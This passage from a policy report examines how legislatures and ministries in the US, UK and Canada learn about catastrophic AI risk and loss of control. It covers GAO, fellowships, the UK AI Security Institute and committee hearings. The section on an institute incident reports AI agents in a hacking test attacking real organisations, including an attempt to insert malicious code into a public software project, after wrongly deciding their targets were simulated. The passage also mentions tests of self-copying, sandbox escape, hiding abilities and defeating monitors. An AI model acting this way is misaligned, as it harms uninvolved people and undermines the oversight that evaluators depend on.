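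*Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, which GAO's acting head, Orice Williams Brown (2026), gave the Senate in April 2026, lists 44 technology assessments since 2019, some still under way. Eight have AI in the title and cover subjects such as drug development, medical diagnosis and the environmental and human effects of generative AI. None is about catastrophic risk from AI or loss of control. GAO does take on grim subjects, since the same list includes the origins of pandemics and how to trace a chemical weapon to its maker. The closest AI study is on cybersecurity. Its questions, which appear in EPTA's *Artificial Intelligence For Cybersecurity*, concern human attackers who use AI and defenders who use it against them.

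This is probably because nobody asked. According to Brown, GAO spends at least 95% of its resources on requests from Congress and duties written into law. When members ask about AI, they tend to ask about other things. In February 2026, for example, the House Science Committee (2026) asked for a review of the laws and regulations that already govern AI. GAO has also published a framework for judging whether the United States is ahead of other countries in AI, and the options for its analysts to consider include ways to improve American competitiveness.

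So an agency could teach Congress about loss of control, but only after some member knows enough to request the study. One informed committee chair could make that request by letter. GAO also offers less formal help. It holds weekly sessions on science and technology for congressional staff, and its technology team gave more than 90 technical consultations in a single year, as Dodaro (2025) told the Senate. A legislative assistant with 20 minutes a week could use a consultation more easily than a long report.

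GAO's capacity is uncertain. The House proposed cutting the agency's 2026 budget by about half, to $415.4 million, according to National Taxpayers Union's *Cutting Congress's Watchdog Would Be a Costly Mistake*. Gene Dodaro, who then led GAO, warned that the cut would eliminate at least 2,200 jobs and undo the effort to build scientific expertise inside Congress, MeriTalk reported. The cut did not become law, but GAO's budget has stayed flat since 2024, and the agency's request for 2027 would still leave it with about 10% fewer staff than it had at the end of 2024.

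In 2024, House leaders also set up a task force of 24 lawmakers from both parties, who met experts in hearings and roundtables and published 66 findings and 89 recommendations that December. Fox News' *Government officials weigh benefits and risks of artificial intelligence* quotes one group that praised the effort but worried that the report put too little emphasis on "catastrophic risks".

A paper from a California State Assembly committee is more direct. It contrasts everyday automated decisions, whose harms are common and concrete, with frontier models, whose risks it calls speculative and remote "for the moment" but possibly "catastrophic or even existential". It mentions evidence that some models deceive people and try to preserve themselves, and asks how the legislature should weigh such risks. The passage is only a few sentences long, and it frames the question so that a legislator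 without technical training can discuss it.

### European counterparts

Several European parliaments have offices like the one Congress closed. The German Bundestag's office published one of the first parliamentary studies of generative AI, about six months after ChatGPT came out. It already had researchers who knew how to write for legislators, so it did not need to recruit them during the AI boom.

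The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989, writes short notes for members of both houses. The House of Lords Library, a separate in-house service, wrote the briefing that distinguishes passive from active loss of control. Even a peer with no staff can therefore get a usable explanation of loss of control from Parliament's own researchers.

In France, the deputies and senators who sit on the parliamentary science office write its reports themselves. They probably learn a good deal from doing so, though their colleagues may learn less. The title of their 2017 report on AI called for the technology to be controlled, useful and "demystified".

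The European Parliament's science and technology panel published a collection of essays on the subject in 2018, *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* In it, the computer scientist Peter Bentley treated runaway superintelligence as a myth, while the mathematician Olle Häggström thought the danger deserved serious attention. Members of the European Parliament therefore had access to both sides of the dispute in one document five years before the extinction statement, though publication didn't ensure that they read it.

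### Three days at Stanford

Universities offer staffers short courses, of which Stanford's is the best documented. According to Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on AI* (2026), the institute selects participants from the mid-level and senior staff who apply, and pays for their flights from Washington, lodging and meals. Fellows cannot apply because the course is for permanent staff. Congressional ethics rules apply to such trips, and the House Committee on Ethics (2024) approved one Appropriations Committee staffer's visit a week before the 2024 course began.

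The 2026 course ran from 10 to 12 August, with fifteen numbered sessions, two laboratory visits and three evening events. The session titles and descriptions in the programme don't mention catastrophic or existential risk. The "Mitigating Risk" session was about safety-critical systems such as driverless vehicles and autonomous aircraft, and one of its two speakers had worked on collision avoidance for planes. The session on national security concentrated on espionage. A session on AI agents came closest to the subject. Its description starts with agents that book travel and order prescription refills, then lists "delegation of control" as a concern, along with disruption to jobs and security flaws.

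Speakers may have raised the subject anyway. Rob Reich, who spoke on governance, had been a senior adviser to the US AI Safety Institute, and the programme left time for questions each morning. OpenAI had disclosed its model's escape from a test only about three weeks earlier, by which time the organisers had presumably settled most of the agenda. Still, they scheduled a full hour on AI's demand for electricity and an evening on American-led innovation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia.

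The first course, in August 2022, had a similar range. Stanford HAI's *HAI Policy Boot Camp* (2022) mentions sessions on the workforce, privacy, deepfakes, health care, climate and competition from China. Fei-Fei Li, one of the institute's directors, said at the time that people outside the field find it hard to separate "the hype or gloom" from what is really happening. A course that leaves out the gloomy predictions does little to help them judge whether those predictions are sound.

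Of the 24 participants in 2026, only a policy counsel to Senator Josh Hawley has a biography that mentions a special interest in AI alignment and control. That participant had evidently encountered the subject already.

These courses reach few people. LegiStorm's *Stanford’s AI boot camp continues to welcome congressional staffers* (2024) reports 24 participants in 2022, 32 in 2023 and 27 in 2024, split about evenly between the parties. A class of 24 is about 0.2% of all congressional aides. Other universities have offered shorter sessions. Bloomberg Law's *AI Boot Camps Offer to Help Congress Navigate New Technology* (2024) describes a Johns Hopkins meeting in Washington for about 50 staffers, and others at Princeton.

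Private money pays for much of this learning. LegiStorm's *Privately financed travel increasingly focused on AI* (2024) found 24 trips with AI as a stated purpose in 2022, about 80 in 2023 and 89 in roughly the first half of 2024. Sponsors had already spent nearly $500,000 on these trips in 2024, over $350,000 more than in all of 2023.

### Fellows and the people who pay them

TechCongress, a fellowship for technologists, places fellows with members of Congress, usually for about a year. The Horizon Fellowship sends specialists in emerging technology to Congress and federal agencies for up to two years. Both programmes screen applicants and pay the fellows with philanthropic money, so an office with no budget for another salary can add an expert at almost no cost. The host office chooses its fellow and sets the work.

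The Foundation for American Innovation instead trains people who already work in government. Its Conservative AI Policy Fellowship is for mid-career staff in Congress and the administration, who keep their jobs during the program. The foundation also helps run a network for more senior policymakers, with dinners, expert sessions and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Samuel Hammond, who directs its AI policy work, told Transformer that technical talent is scarce in Washington, "especially on the right". Aides come to him saying that their boss "wants to do something on AI" but has given no further direction.

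Such an aide might well hear about loss of control from the Foundation for American Innovation. The foundation warned in *Congress Needs Foresight on Future AI Risks* that nobody has the technical understanding to steer AI reliably towards human values, and that this "could be far more dangerous than any other concerns".

Critics object that whoever pays for the expert may shape what the office learns. Transformer reports complaints that the fellowships too often have links to the technology industry. A fellow who hopes to work for an AI company next year has a reason to go easy on it, even if nobody asks for favours. Horizon, meanwhile, has drawn much of its funding from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker that has long treated catastrophic risk from AI as one of its main causes, so a lawmaker who thinks extinction risk is a distraction could see a Horizon fellow as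 the donor's advocate.

Horizon responds that it is nonpartisan and takes no policy positions, and that fellows work for their host offices. This answers the concern that donors instruct fellows reasonably well. It is less convincing about selection, because a programme can influence Congress simply by choosing people who already care about particular risks. Researchers could test whether that happens by comparing the bills and hearing questions from offices that hosted a fellow with those from similar offices that applied and didn't get one.

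Universities have interests too, though milder ones. Stanford's directors told staffers in the welcome letter to the 2026 boot camp that lasting American leadership in AI requires sustained investment in academic research. The chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips whose export Congress regulates, spoke at dinner. Experts with no stake are hard to find, so a staffer is probably safer consulting several whose interests conflict than relying on one who seems to have none.

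Kosar regards privately funded fellowships as broadly good, especially when they persuade skilled people to stay in government. But he asks why Congress relies on outsiders for expertise "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself". The usual answer is that Congress cannot match the salaries and shares that AI companies offer. Kosar accepts that public offices won't attract people at the cutting edge, but he thinks they could attract people who know far more than the average legislator. That should be enough for explaining catastrophic risk, since an adviser doesn't need to have trained a frontier model to explain why developers can't guarantee what goals it will have. A permanent employee would also be available to advise on later bills, whereas a fellow leaves with the knowledge after a year.

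Kosar attributes the lack of hiring to politics. Congress can make its support agencies as large as it likes with little effect on the federal budget, but voters tend to assume it already has too many staff. On 30 April 2026 a House subcommittee approved a bill to cut GAO's funding by $200 million, which would eliminate 1,000 jobs, according to POGO's *Weakening GAO Harms Taxpayers and Decreases Accountability*. The cut is about twice what Graves thinks a new technology office would need each year.

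## How do ministries learn about the risk, and does parliament learn it from them?

Governments have hired some of the AI specialists that legislatures mostly lack. In Britain, they work at the AI Security Institute, which tests the most capable models and advises ministers. The then minister Feryal Clark (2025) wrote in *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*, an answer to a parliamentary question, that the institute's purpose is "to equip governments" with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. MPs and peers can read what the institute publishes and ask ministers about the rest.

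### What the institute has that Parliament lacks

The institute's main advantage is its access to models. Developers let it test some models before release and with some safety filters switched off, so researchers can measure what a model can do, including things that customers can't make it do. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists tests of whether AI agents can copy themselves to other machines, break out of a sealed test environment or hide their abilities from an examiner. One team attacks the internal monitors that AI companies use to watch their own systems. In July 2026 the institute reported that models had cheated in all its tests of hacking ability.

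A parliamentary library would need a laboratory and the companies' permission to do this work. The institute needs that permission too, since it describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary.

The AI Security Institute also works with organisations that handle secrets, including the National Cyber Security Centre and the defence ministry's science laboratory. Its researchers may not all see classified material, though. According to its careers page, some jobs need no security vetting, and it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work. The highest clearance listed on the page usually requires at least ten years' residence in the UK.

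The AI Security Institute pays well above normal civil service rates to recruit researchers who could work for AI companies. Its job advertisement *Technical Programme Manager* offered £85,000 to £95,000 at the lowest of three levels, where a "technical talent allowance" at least doubled the base salary of £42,495. The top level paid up to £135,000. Another advertisement, *Workstream Lead*, placed the job outside the usual pay framework for digital staff and made the successful candidate responsible for getting research results to the right people in government. The institute also agreed a special hiring process with the regulator of civil service recruitment, which has since used the approach elsewhere, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

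The AI Safety Institute had around 250 staff, according to *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, an undated job advertisement from before the institute changed its name. GAO's technology team is less than half that size and covers all of science.

Ministries also have permanent officials who stay when ministers leave, though some of the institute's staff are on fixed terms. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists a research engineer and a technical engagement lead whom the institute hired for 24 months. That is still about twice as long as a technologist on a TechCongress fellowship usually spends in a congressional office.

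Until July 2026 the institute belonged to the science ministry, which Andy Burnham's new government then disbanded. A minister told peers that the institute would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* quotes the crossbench peer Lionel Tarassenko, who warned that a new organisation takes twelve months to get going, "an eternity in AI". The institute is now closer to the Prime Minister, but Parliament may find it harder to follow because Commons committees mostly scrutinise particular departments, and the science committee's department no longer exists.

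### An incident in the institute's own tests

In July 2026, security staff at the AI Security Institute noticed unusual data leaving a test system. According to the institute's *Incident Report*, AI agents working on a hacking exercise had used their internet access to act against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. A human maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

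In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reported on simulated versions of the exercise. It concentrated on Mythos 5, the Anthropic model behind most of the incident. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models produced similar results. The AI Security Institute thought this mattered beyond its own tests because people increasingly leave AI to carry out long tasks unsupervised (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, 2026).

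This is direct evidence that developers can't yet guarantee how their systems will pursue a goal. Few outsiders could have produced it, because the researchers needed records of the original runs and access to the model. It is weaker evidence that AI could escape human control, because the agents were trying to complete their assigned task, and the institute found that none had tried to break out of the sealed part of the test environment.

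The institute was also investigating its own mistakes. It had deliberately allowed internet access, and admitted that it should have reconsidered this sooner as models improved. The model's developer, Anthropic, published its own analysis on the same day in October, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Both organisations had a stake in the findings. In August the institute had said it intended to have METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, review the incident.

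### How other governments find out

The closest American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share research and access. Later that year, the two institutes examined new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. In July 2026 they reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was less capable at hacking than the leading American models. Officials in one government can therefore learn about a model from colleagues in another without either legislature taking part.

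Officials in the European Union depend less on companies' goodwill. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, which runs the AI Office, demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. The Commission can fine companies that refuse.

Canada has about a dozen outside experts who regularly advise policymakers, according to Transformer. A group that small can explain research to a minister but could hardly run a testing programme. Canada also has a safety institute, which partnered with Britain's in 2024.

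Britain also borrows experts from industry. Computer Weekly reported that the science ministry set out to hire 25 specialists on year-long secondments. In a Lords debate on 29 January 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath mentioned another scheme, then two days old, to bring AI experts into government (Parallel Parliament, 2026). People on secondment know how companies work now, but they may want to return to those companies, which creates the same conflict of interest that fellows in Congress have.

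An uninformed legislature causes different problems in different systems. Kosar told Transformer that civil servants do more of the policy work in a parliamentary system, while Congress has to write the laws itself. A well-informed British ministry could therefore draft a competent bill on loss of control even if few MPs understood the risk. MPs would need their own knowledge mainly to see what the bill left out, or to ask why there was no bill.

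### From researchers to a minister's speech

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told an audience of defence and foreign policy officials that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs" (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). Kyle had taken office about seven months before the speech, and he told ITN that he had been working with the institute and seeing its work since then.

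Kyle used the institute's findings mostly to warn about misuse. Models had reached PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions, and testers had got around the safeguards of every model they tried. For the danger from AI systems themselves, he cited the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which was also available to backbenchers. His advantage here was probably that experts could tell him which parts of the public evidence mattered. He gave no probability, and in the same speech rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists".

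Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, to explain why he had renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He repeated the warning that risks might come from the models themselves but left out the statement that losing control would be catastrophic. His examples of serious risks were weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He may have kept the letter short because it was about a change of name, but a committee member who read only the letter would have received a milder warning than the audience in Munich.

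Campaigners helped bring the stronger version to Parliament. García Martínez, the ControlAI adviser, cited Kyle's Munich words in briefings as evidence that the government itself acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI, so some parliamentarians may have learned of the minister's view from a lobbyist.

Ministers kept using similar language. On 26 January 2026 Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a junior technology minister, answered Lord Hunt's question about regulating superintelligent AI. When another peer asked about the economic risks, she cited the institute's finding of a sharp rise in AI capabilities over the past 18 months, with further growth "almost certain". Eleven months earlier, Kyle had also spoken of an 18-month rise and called further improvement "almost certain". This suggests that both ministers were using lines supplied by officials, which is normal in government. A confident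 answer in Parliament is therefore weak evidence of how well a minister understands the subject.

Lloyd mentioned the institute in five of seven replies, according to the Hansard text in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). Hunt, not Lloyd, quoted the institute's starkest warning, that a worst case "could lead to catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems". Lloyd replied that the government took the institute's advice very seriously, and later called the limits of human control "one of the most pertinent questions" about superintelligence. Lloyd didn't say how likely the worst case was, or what result would lead the government to change its policy.

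### What reaches Parliament

Parliament can read some of the institute's work directly. The institute published about 40 posts between February and October 2026, including its account of the July incident. Many are for other researchers, such as one on how to use computing power efficiently during tests, and few MPs have a staffer with time to pick out the ones that matter.

Parliament's own researchers can do some of that. In December 2025 the institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a plain summary of two years of testing. The House of Lords Library drew on it in a briefing for a debate on 8 January 2026, but the library still depended on what the institute chose to publish.

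Written questions let members ask for something specific. In February 2026 one member asked what the government had done to assess whether risk modelling for frontier AI was adequate. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, began the answer by describing what the institute was for. In another answer that day, Narayan wrote that "many experts" took seriously the possibility of losing control of advanced AI, and that the institute was studying abilities that might help AI evade human control. These admissions are useful for an MP to quote, but an MP would also need to know how current models had performed in those studies, and would have to ask for those results specifically.

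Ministries learn about the risk most quickly through the Prime Minister. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Leung then moved to part-time roles as the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce.

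On 29 November the institute's directors wrote to Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They told him AI could advance faster than anyone's ability to control it, according to BriefTea's *Burnham pushes 2027 AI safety deal after DWP cyber attack*, a summary of a BBC report. The next day Burnham gave a parliamentary committee a similar warning and called for an international agreement in 2027. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that these methods would work on more powerful systems.

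The institute's judgement took about a day to reach MPs. The Prime Minister's office put the four-page letter online that afternoon, so the committee had at most a few hours with the published text. That was enough time to learn the conclusion, but hardly enough to find an outside expert who could suggest questions about it.

### Secrecy and the problem of checking a ministry

The government keeps some test results secret. In Munich, Kyle said he had told the institute to test open and closed models from any country. He said the government "can't discuss these results publicly" but would share them with allies. An official in Washington might therefore read an assessment that the chair of the Commons science committee could see only if ministers offered a private briefing.

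There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A detailed account of how testers defeated a safeguard would help attackers do the same. If developers train a model on published test questions, the test may no longer measure much. Companies might also stop volunteering their unreleased models if public reports revealed trade secrets or every embarrassing result, which would leave both the institute and Parliament knowing less.

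Ministers have their own reasons to prefer some findings to others. Kyle told the Munich audience that testing was not a "blocker to innovation", and on the same day the government announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, on using AI for economic growth. This does not mean that anyone has suppressed a result. But if a minister did play one down, MPs who depended on the same ministry for their evidence would have trouble noticing. Capable specialists can also make mistakes in good faith, as the institute did in its handling of internet access.

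Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee reads secret material, but its members can't share those secrets with other MPs. The committee mainly oversees the intelligence agencies MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, and the institute isn't one of them.

Parliament can have to take a lot on trust, as a current case about encryption shows. On 3 December 2026 Burnham's office agreed with the US National Security Agency that recent breakthroughs by AI companies might seriously threaten encryption, though not imminently or everywhere (The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026)). An MP would struggle to check whether the threat isn't imminent. If the assessment rests on secret evidence, publishing that evidence could help attackers, so the MP would need a trusted expert with permission to see it.

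It is much easier to justify keeping test methods secret than keeping the conclusions secret. Kyle was able to announce that testers had got past every model's safeguards without revealing their methods, and the institute described its July incident in some detail, including its own errors. The government could presumably also tell a committee which models had failed other tests and how sure the testers were. Parliament could make the institute less dependent on companies by passing a law that guarantees it access to their models. For now, ministers largely decide which unpublished findings MPs hear about, and the November letter became public because the Prime Minister's office published it.

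## What do committee hearings teach lawmakers about existential risk?

Lawmakers can invite experts to a committee hearing and question them in public, without relying on ministers to pass on what experts think. Anyone can read the transcript afterwards. Since 2023, committees in London, Washington and Ottawa have heard from scientists who think AI could kill everyone. The members' questions in these transcripts are some of the best evidence of how much lawmakers understand, although staffers often draft them.

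### How a hearing comes about

In the US Congress, committee members and their staff look for possible witnesses, but the chair makes the final decision on whom to invite. *How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, describes the other rules. Since 1970, the minority party has had the right to call its own witnesses on at least one day of each hearing. No rule limits the number of witnesses, and a committee can compel someone to testify. Some chairs want a range of opinions, while others want a single point of view. A chair who considers loss of control of AI science fiction could hold hearings on AI for a year without any witness explaining that risk.

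Learning is only one purpose of hearings. Congressional committees hold them to gather information and opinions on legislation, oversee government agencies, investigate events and, in the Senate, examine the president's nominees. Members also use them to promote their party's agenda and justify how they intend to vote. Ban, Park and You (2025) write in *How Congress Gathers Information*, a summary of their book on hearings, that legislators choose witnesses who suit their goals, so hearings can "both illuminate and distort" policymaking.

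Committee hearings leave little time for detail. In the Canadian House of Commons, a witness typically has five minutes for an opening statement, and members then ask questions in turns of five or six minutes, including the answers. One session on superintelligence in December 2025 had at least eight such turns, which were allotted 43 minutes in total. Written evidence can go into more detail, and people who aren't invited to testify can submit it, but few members have staff with time to read it.

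### Who testifies in Congress

Ban and colleagues collected records of 74,082 congressional hearings from 1960 to 2018, with 755,540 witnesses, and sorted the witnesses into 18 types by the organisation they represented. About 3% had no recorded affiliation. The rest divide as follows:

| Type of witness | Share |
|---|---|
| Federal officials | 24.98% |
| State and local government | 10.56% |
| Congress itself, including its support agencies | 9.81% |
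| Membership associations | 9.44% |
| Corporations | 8.85% |
| Think tanks and universities | 8.45% |
| Nonprofits | 7.52% |
| Trade associations | 6.48% |
| Ten smaller types, such as labour unions and private citizens | about 14% |

Researchers and corporations have testified almost equally often. But trade associations also speak for companies, and together with corporations they make up about 15% of witnesses.

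The House heard 29,665 witnesses in the two-year Congress that began in 1977. The number of witnesses in Congress has since fallen to about a fifth of its peak, though researchers' share has gradually risen.

Ban and colleagues compared what different witnesses contribute by counting words associated with analysis in House transcripts from 1997 to 2016. These words made up the largest share of testimony from federal officials and researchers, and the smallest share from private citizens and religious groups. The gap between officials and citizens was about 32 words in an average testimony of 1,923. The measure is crude because a mistaken analysis can contain as many of these words as a sound one, and the count doesn't show whether any member followed the argument.

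Committees call more researchers and officials when they are not considering a specific bill. When they are, they turn more to unions, trade associations and membership groups, which can tell them who will support the bill and who will object. Ban and colleagues attribute the difference to chairs having less to defend and more reason to learn before they have taken a position. Corporations also appear more often when there is no bill, so an exploratory hearing is a good opportunity for a scientist to explain loss of control, but also for an AI company to shape lawmakers' first impressions.

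Party politics also affects the choice of witnesses. When the president's party does not control the House, the share of federal officials falls by 2.6 percentage points and the share of researchers rises by two.

Ban and colleagues used the 1995 closure of the Office of Technology Assessment to test whether committees call more outside scientists after losing in-house ones. They compared the two House committees that had relied on the office most, Energy and Commerce and the science committee, with the other committees before and after the closure. Researchers' share of the two committees' witnesses fell by at least 24% relative to the other committees and stayed lower in the following years. Researchers had averaged only 7.3% of witnesses beforehand, so this was a drop of a little under two percentage points.

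Ban and colleagues suggest that the office's staff had helped committees find scientists and sort through competing expert opinions. Congress also cut committee staff in 1995, which left fewer people to do that work. The comparison covers only two committees, in a year when a new party had just taken over the House, so the closure may not explain the whole drop. Their explanation is still plausible, because a committee with no technical staff may not know which expert to call.

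Researchers who are invited to testify may face speeches instead of questions. In *Scientists in Congress*, Ban, Park and You examined how members treated witnesses from universities and think tanks in hearings from 1997 to 2018. They measured how much members engaged with analysis and how much they grandstanded, meaning used their turn to send a political message. Members of both parties grandstanded more towards researchers, especially those from think tanks and on issues that divide the parties. Republicans grandstanded more than Democrats and engaged less with the analysis, particularly when the witness came from a university. Members whose constituents had less education also grandstanded more. These transcripts predate the AI hearings, and the pattern may be weaker on extinction risk, where party lines are less settled.

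### London and Washington in 2023

In January 2023, four months before the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction risk, Michael Cohen and Michael Osborne, two machine-learning researchers from Oxford, gave evidence to the House of Commons science committee. Cohen told MPs that superhuman AI could kill everyone. The committee's interim report that August listed twelve challenges in governing AI, with the existential challenge last, after subjects such as bias, copyright and employment.

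On 25 July 2023, Senator Blumenthal's subcommittee heard testimony from Russell, Bengio and Amodei. All three had signed the extinction statement, but they stressed different dangers. Russell explained the problem of controlling AI, and Bengio asked for research into countermeasures against AI that escapes control. Amodei concentrated on misuse, warning that within two to three years AI might enable many more people to carry out biological attacks. A senator who listened mainly to Amodei could have left worried only about biological attacks.

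Blumenthal's own remarks had changed. In May the senator had guessed that Altman's greatest fear was unemployment. Ten weeks later, according to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026), Blumenthal thought that superhuman AI might be only "a couple of years away". Bengio and Russell had both signed the experts' call for a pause in AI development, but Blumenthal said of it, "I don't think it's going to happen." By then Blumenthal had moved well beyond awareness and had a view on how soon the technology might arrive and what was politically possible. The remark left open whether a pause would be a good idea.

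Leach studied all six hearings in the subcommittee's series on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, which included 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach grouped passages by theme to find ideas about AI that industry representatives put forward and senators took up. Three were common: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are building it in line with American values.

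Leach's most useful finding is that caveats tend to disappear. Altman told the senators that AI might one day help cure cancer, but added that current systems could not. In July, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without the caveat. Warnings could lose their caveats in the same way, because "might cause extinction under certain conditions" is also easy to shorten.

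Leach argues that senators rule out slowing AI down because they believe it is inevitable. That is a fair reading of Senator Blumenthal's remark about a pause, but Leach goes too far in suggesting that Blumenthal had given up on meaningfully shaping AI. Blumenthal compared AI companies to prospectors in a gold rush with few law enforcers around, which sounds like an argument for enforcement. In September 2023, he and Senator Hawley proposed requiring developers of advanced models to have a licence.

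Leach's treatment of Russell is also debatable. Russell told the senators that artificial general intelligence could be worth at least $14 quadrillion, "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward". Leach classifies this as a claim about benefits, but it also helps explain why companies keep going despite the danger, which was the subject of Russell's testimony. Another reader might have classified the passage differently, but Leach was the only coder and doesn't report checking whether others would agree. The paper gives examples of each theme but doesn't count how often each appears. Leach was also looking specifically for ideas that favour industry or equate technology with progress, so other themes, including extinction, could easily have received less attention.

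The number of industry witnesses is uncertain. Leach writes that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, but the paper's appendix lists 21 participants. Eight of them are labelled only as technology industry. The total is eleven if it includes academics and researchers who are also labelled as industry, such as Bengio, and thirteen if it also includes two people labelled as formerly in the industry. Leach's abstract describes the participants as "overwhelmingly" from the industry, which is too strong for eight out of 21. Still, eight is 38% of the participants, while only 8.85% of all congressional witnesses come from corporations.

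The Senate also received a written warning in December 2023 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction by default. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, prepared it for one of the closed forums on AI that Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, organised. Two years later, members of the Canadian Parliament discussed MIRI's ideas in public.

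### Canada's ethics committee

The Canadian House committee on access to information, privacy and ethics heard warnings about existential risk at least four times in ten weeks during a study of AI and its regulation. MIRI's chief executive testified in late November 2025. On 1 December the committee heard Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who run Conjecture, an AI safety research firm (House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, 2025). Alfour also helped found ControlAI, the nonprofit whose staff briefed British parliamentarians, and Leahy advises it. The committee therefore heard much of what ControlAI says in private meetings, including the 2023 extinction statement, the point that AI is "grown, not built" and Amodei's 3%.

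Leahy recommended that Canada publicly recognise superintelligence as an extinction risk, start negotiating an international ban on developing it, and prevent its development on Canadian soil. Alfour was about to give an example of what Canada could do at home when the chair stopped him because time had run out.

Gabriel Hardy, the first questioner, asked whether other countries would simply take the lead if Canada stopped. The chair gave Alfour 20 seconds to answer, and he got only partway through the first of three concerns he saw in the question. About 15 minutes later, the Conservative Michael Barrett raised much the same objection, citing Russia and China. This time the committee heard a full answer, which was that no country could control a superintelligent system, so building one would harm its owner too. The witnesses wanted international agreements because, until AI reaches that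 level, countries do gain from having more powerful AI than their rivals.

Other questions showed different levels of knowledge. Linda Lapointe, a Liberal, said the committee usually heard about AI's positive aspects, and called the testimony "very disturbing". That suggests the warning was fairly new to her, but she asked a good practical question about safety institutes: "what exactly would you measure?" She learned that one useful measure is how many people a company needs to develop its next AI system, because a low number could mean that AI is close to improving itself without human help.

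Abdelhaq Sari asked whether the witnesses wanted to "halt the development of these technologies or halt their use". He pointed out that borders matter for nuclear weapons but much less for software that people can use from anywhere. He evidently understood both the proposal and one of its main difficulties. Sari later told the committee that he had worked in the field, so he probably did not learn this at the hearing.

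Luc Thériault of the Bloc Québécois shows more clearly how members can learn from a series of hearings. He described the previous week's testimony from MIRI's chief executive, who thought a global shutdown was not yet politically feasible and wanted governments to build an "off-switch" to stop advanced AI later. Thériault asked Leahy and Alfour about this idea. They saw value in it but warned that by the time anyone recognised a superintelligent system, it would be too late to use the switch. Thériault then asked how governments could restrict the technologies that lead to superintelligence, a subject the witnesses had mentioned several times.

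On 26 January 2026, the ethics committee heard Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the nonprofit AI Governance and Safety Canada. Barrett asked what evidence justified urgent action, and how to avoid policies "driven by fear". Tessari L'Allié pointed to scams, cyberattacks and suicides linked to chatbots as early warning signs. He conceded that these alone would not justify action across the whole of government. He based the case for that on where AI was heading, citing what the companies said they were building and what experts and former employees predicted.

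Barrett spent the rest of his time on deepfakes and vulnerable chatbot users, and concluded that Parliament "might first have to address" these problems. That priority is not unreasonable, since the evidence for present harms is much more concrete. Another member, Michael Cooper, also turned to chatbots and teenagers. Thériault instead asked whether defending Canada against ever more powerful AI was "a losing strategy", and whether it would eventually be necessary to stop development. He had worked out for himself that no defence helps against a system that can defeat all defences, and Tessari L'Allié agreed.

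A week later, on 2 February, the committee heard Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger, a machine-learning professor in Montreal who said he had initiated the 2023 extinction statement. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #25 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, Krueger said superintelligence was about five years away if nobody acted, and that existing tests could show that an AI system was dangerous but not that it was safe. He suggested that governments could, if necessary, get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them.

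Aguirre and Tegmark then recommended independent safety checks before AI products go on sale, like those for medicines. A member may have wondered what such checks were for if no test can show that a system is safe. The two positions are compatible because Aguirre had in mind tools built for one purpose, such as detecting cancer, while Krueger was talking about superintelligence. But that explanation was spread over three five-minute speeches.

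Barrett asked Aguirre what minimum safeguards Canada needed and how to change the direction of an industry that was giving customers what they wanted. Lapointe observed that the committee had heard from only one woman and asked whether women researchers saw the risks differently. She had noticed that the choice of witnesses affects what a committee learns, which is easy to overlook when the witnesses agree.

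Hearings can also prepare members to question a minister. In December, Thériault complained that Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, did not want to meet the committee. Solomon appeared on 5 February, three days after Krueger, so members had recent testimony they could ask him about.

The committee's overall view of the warnings is harder to determine. In late April 2026, its chair said that competing priorities and "parliamentary gamesmanship" were keeping members from subjects such as AI, according to The Wire Report's *AI, access to information studies delayed by other priorities at ETHI committee* (2026). Unlike questions from individual members, a committee report would require members from different parties to agree on how seriously to take the risk of extinction.

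### Hinton's ten minutes

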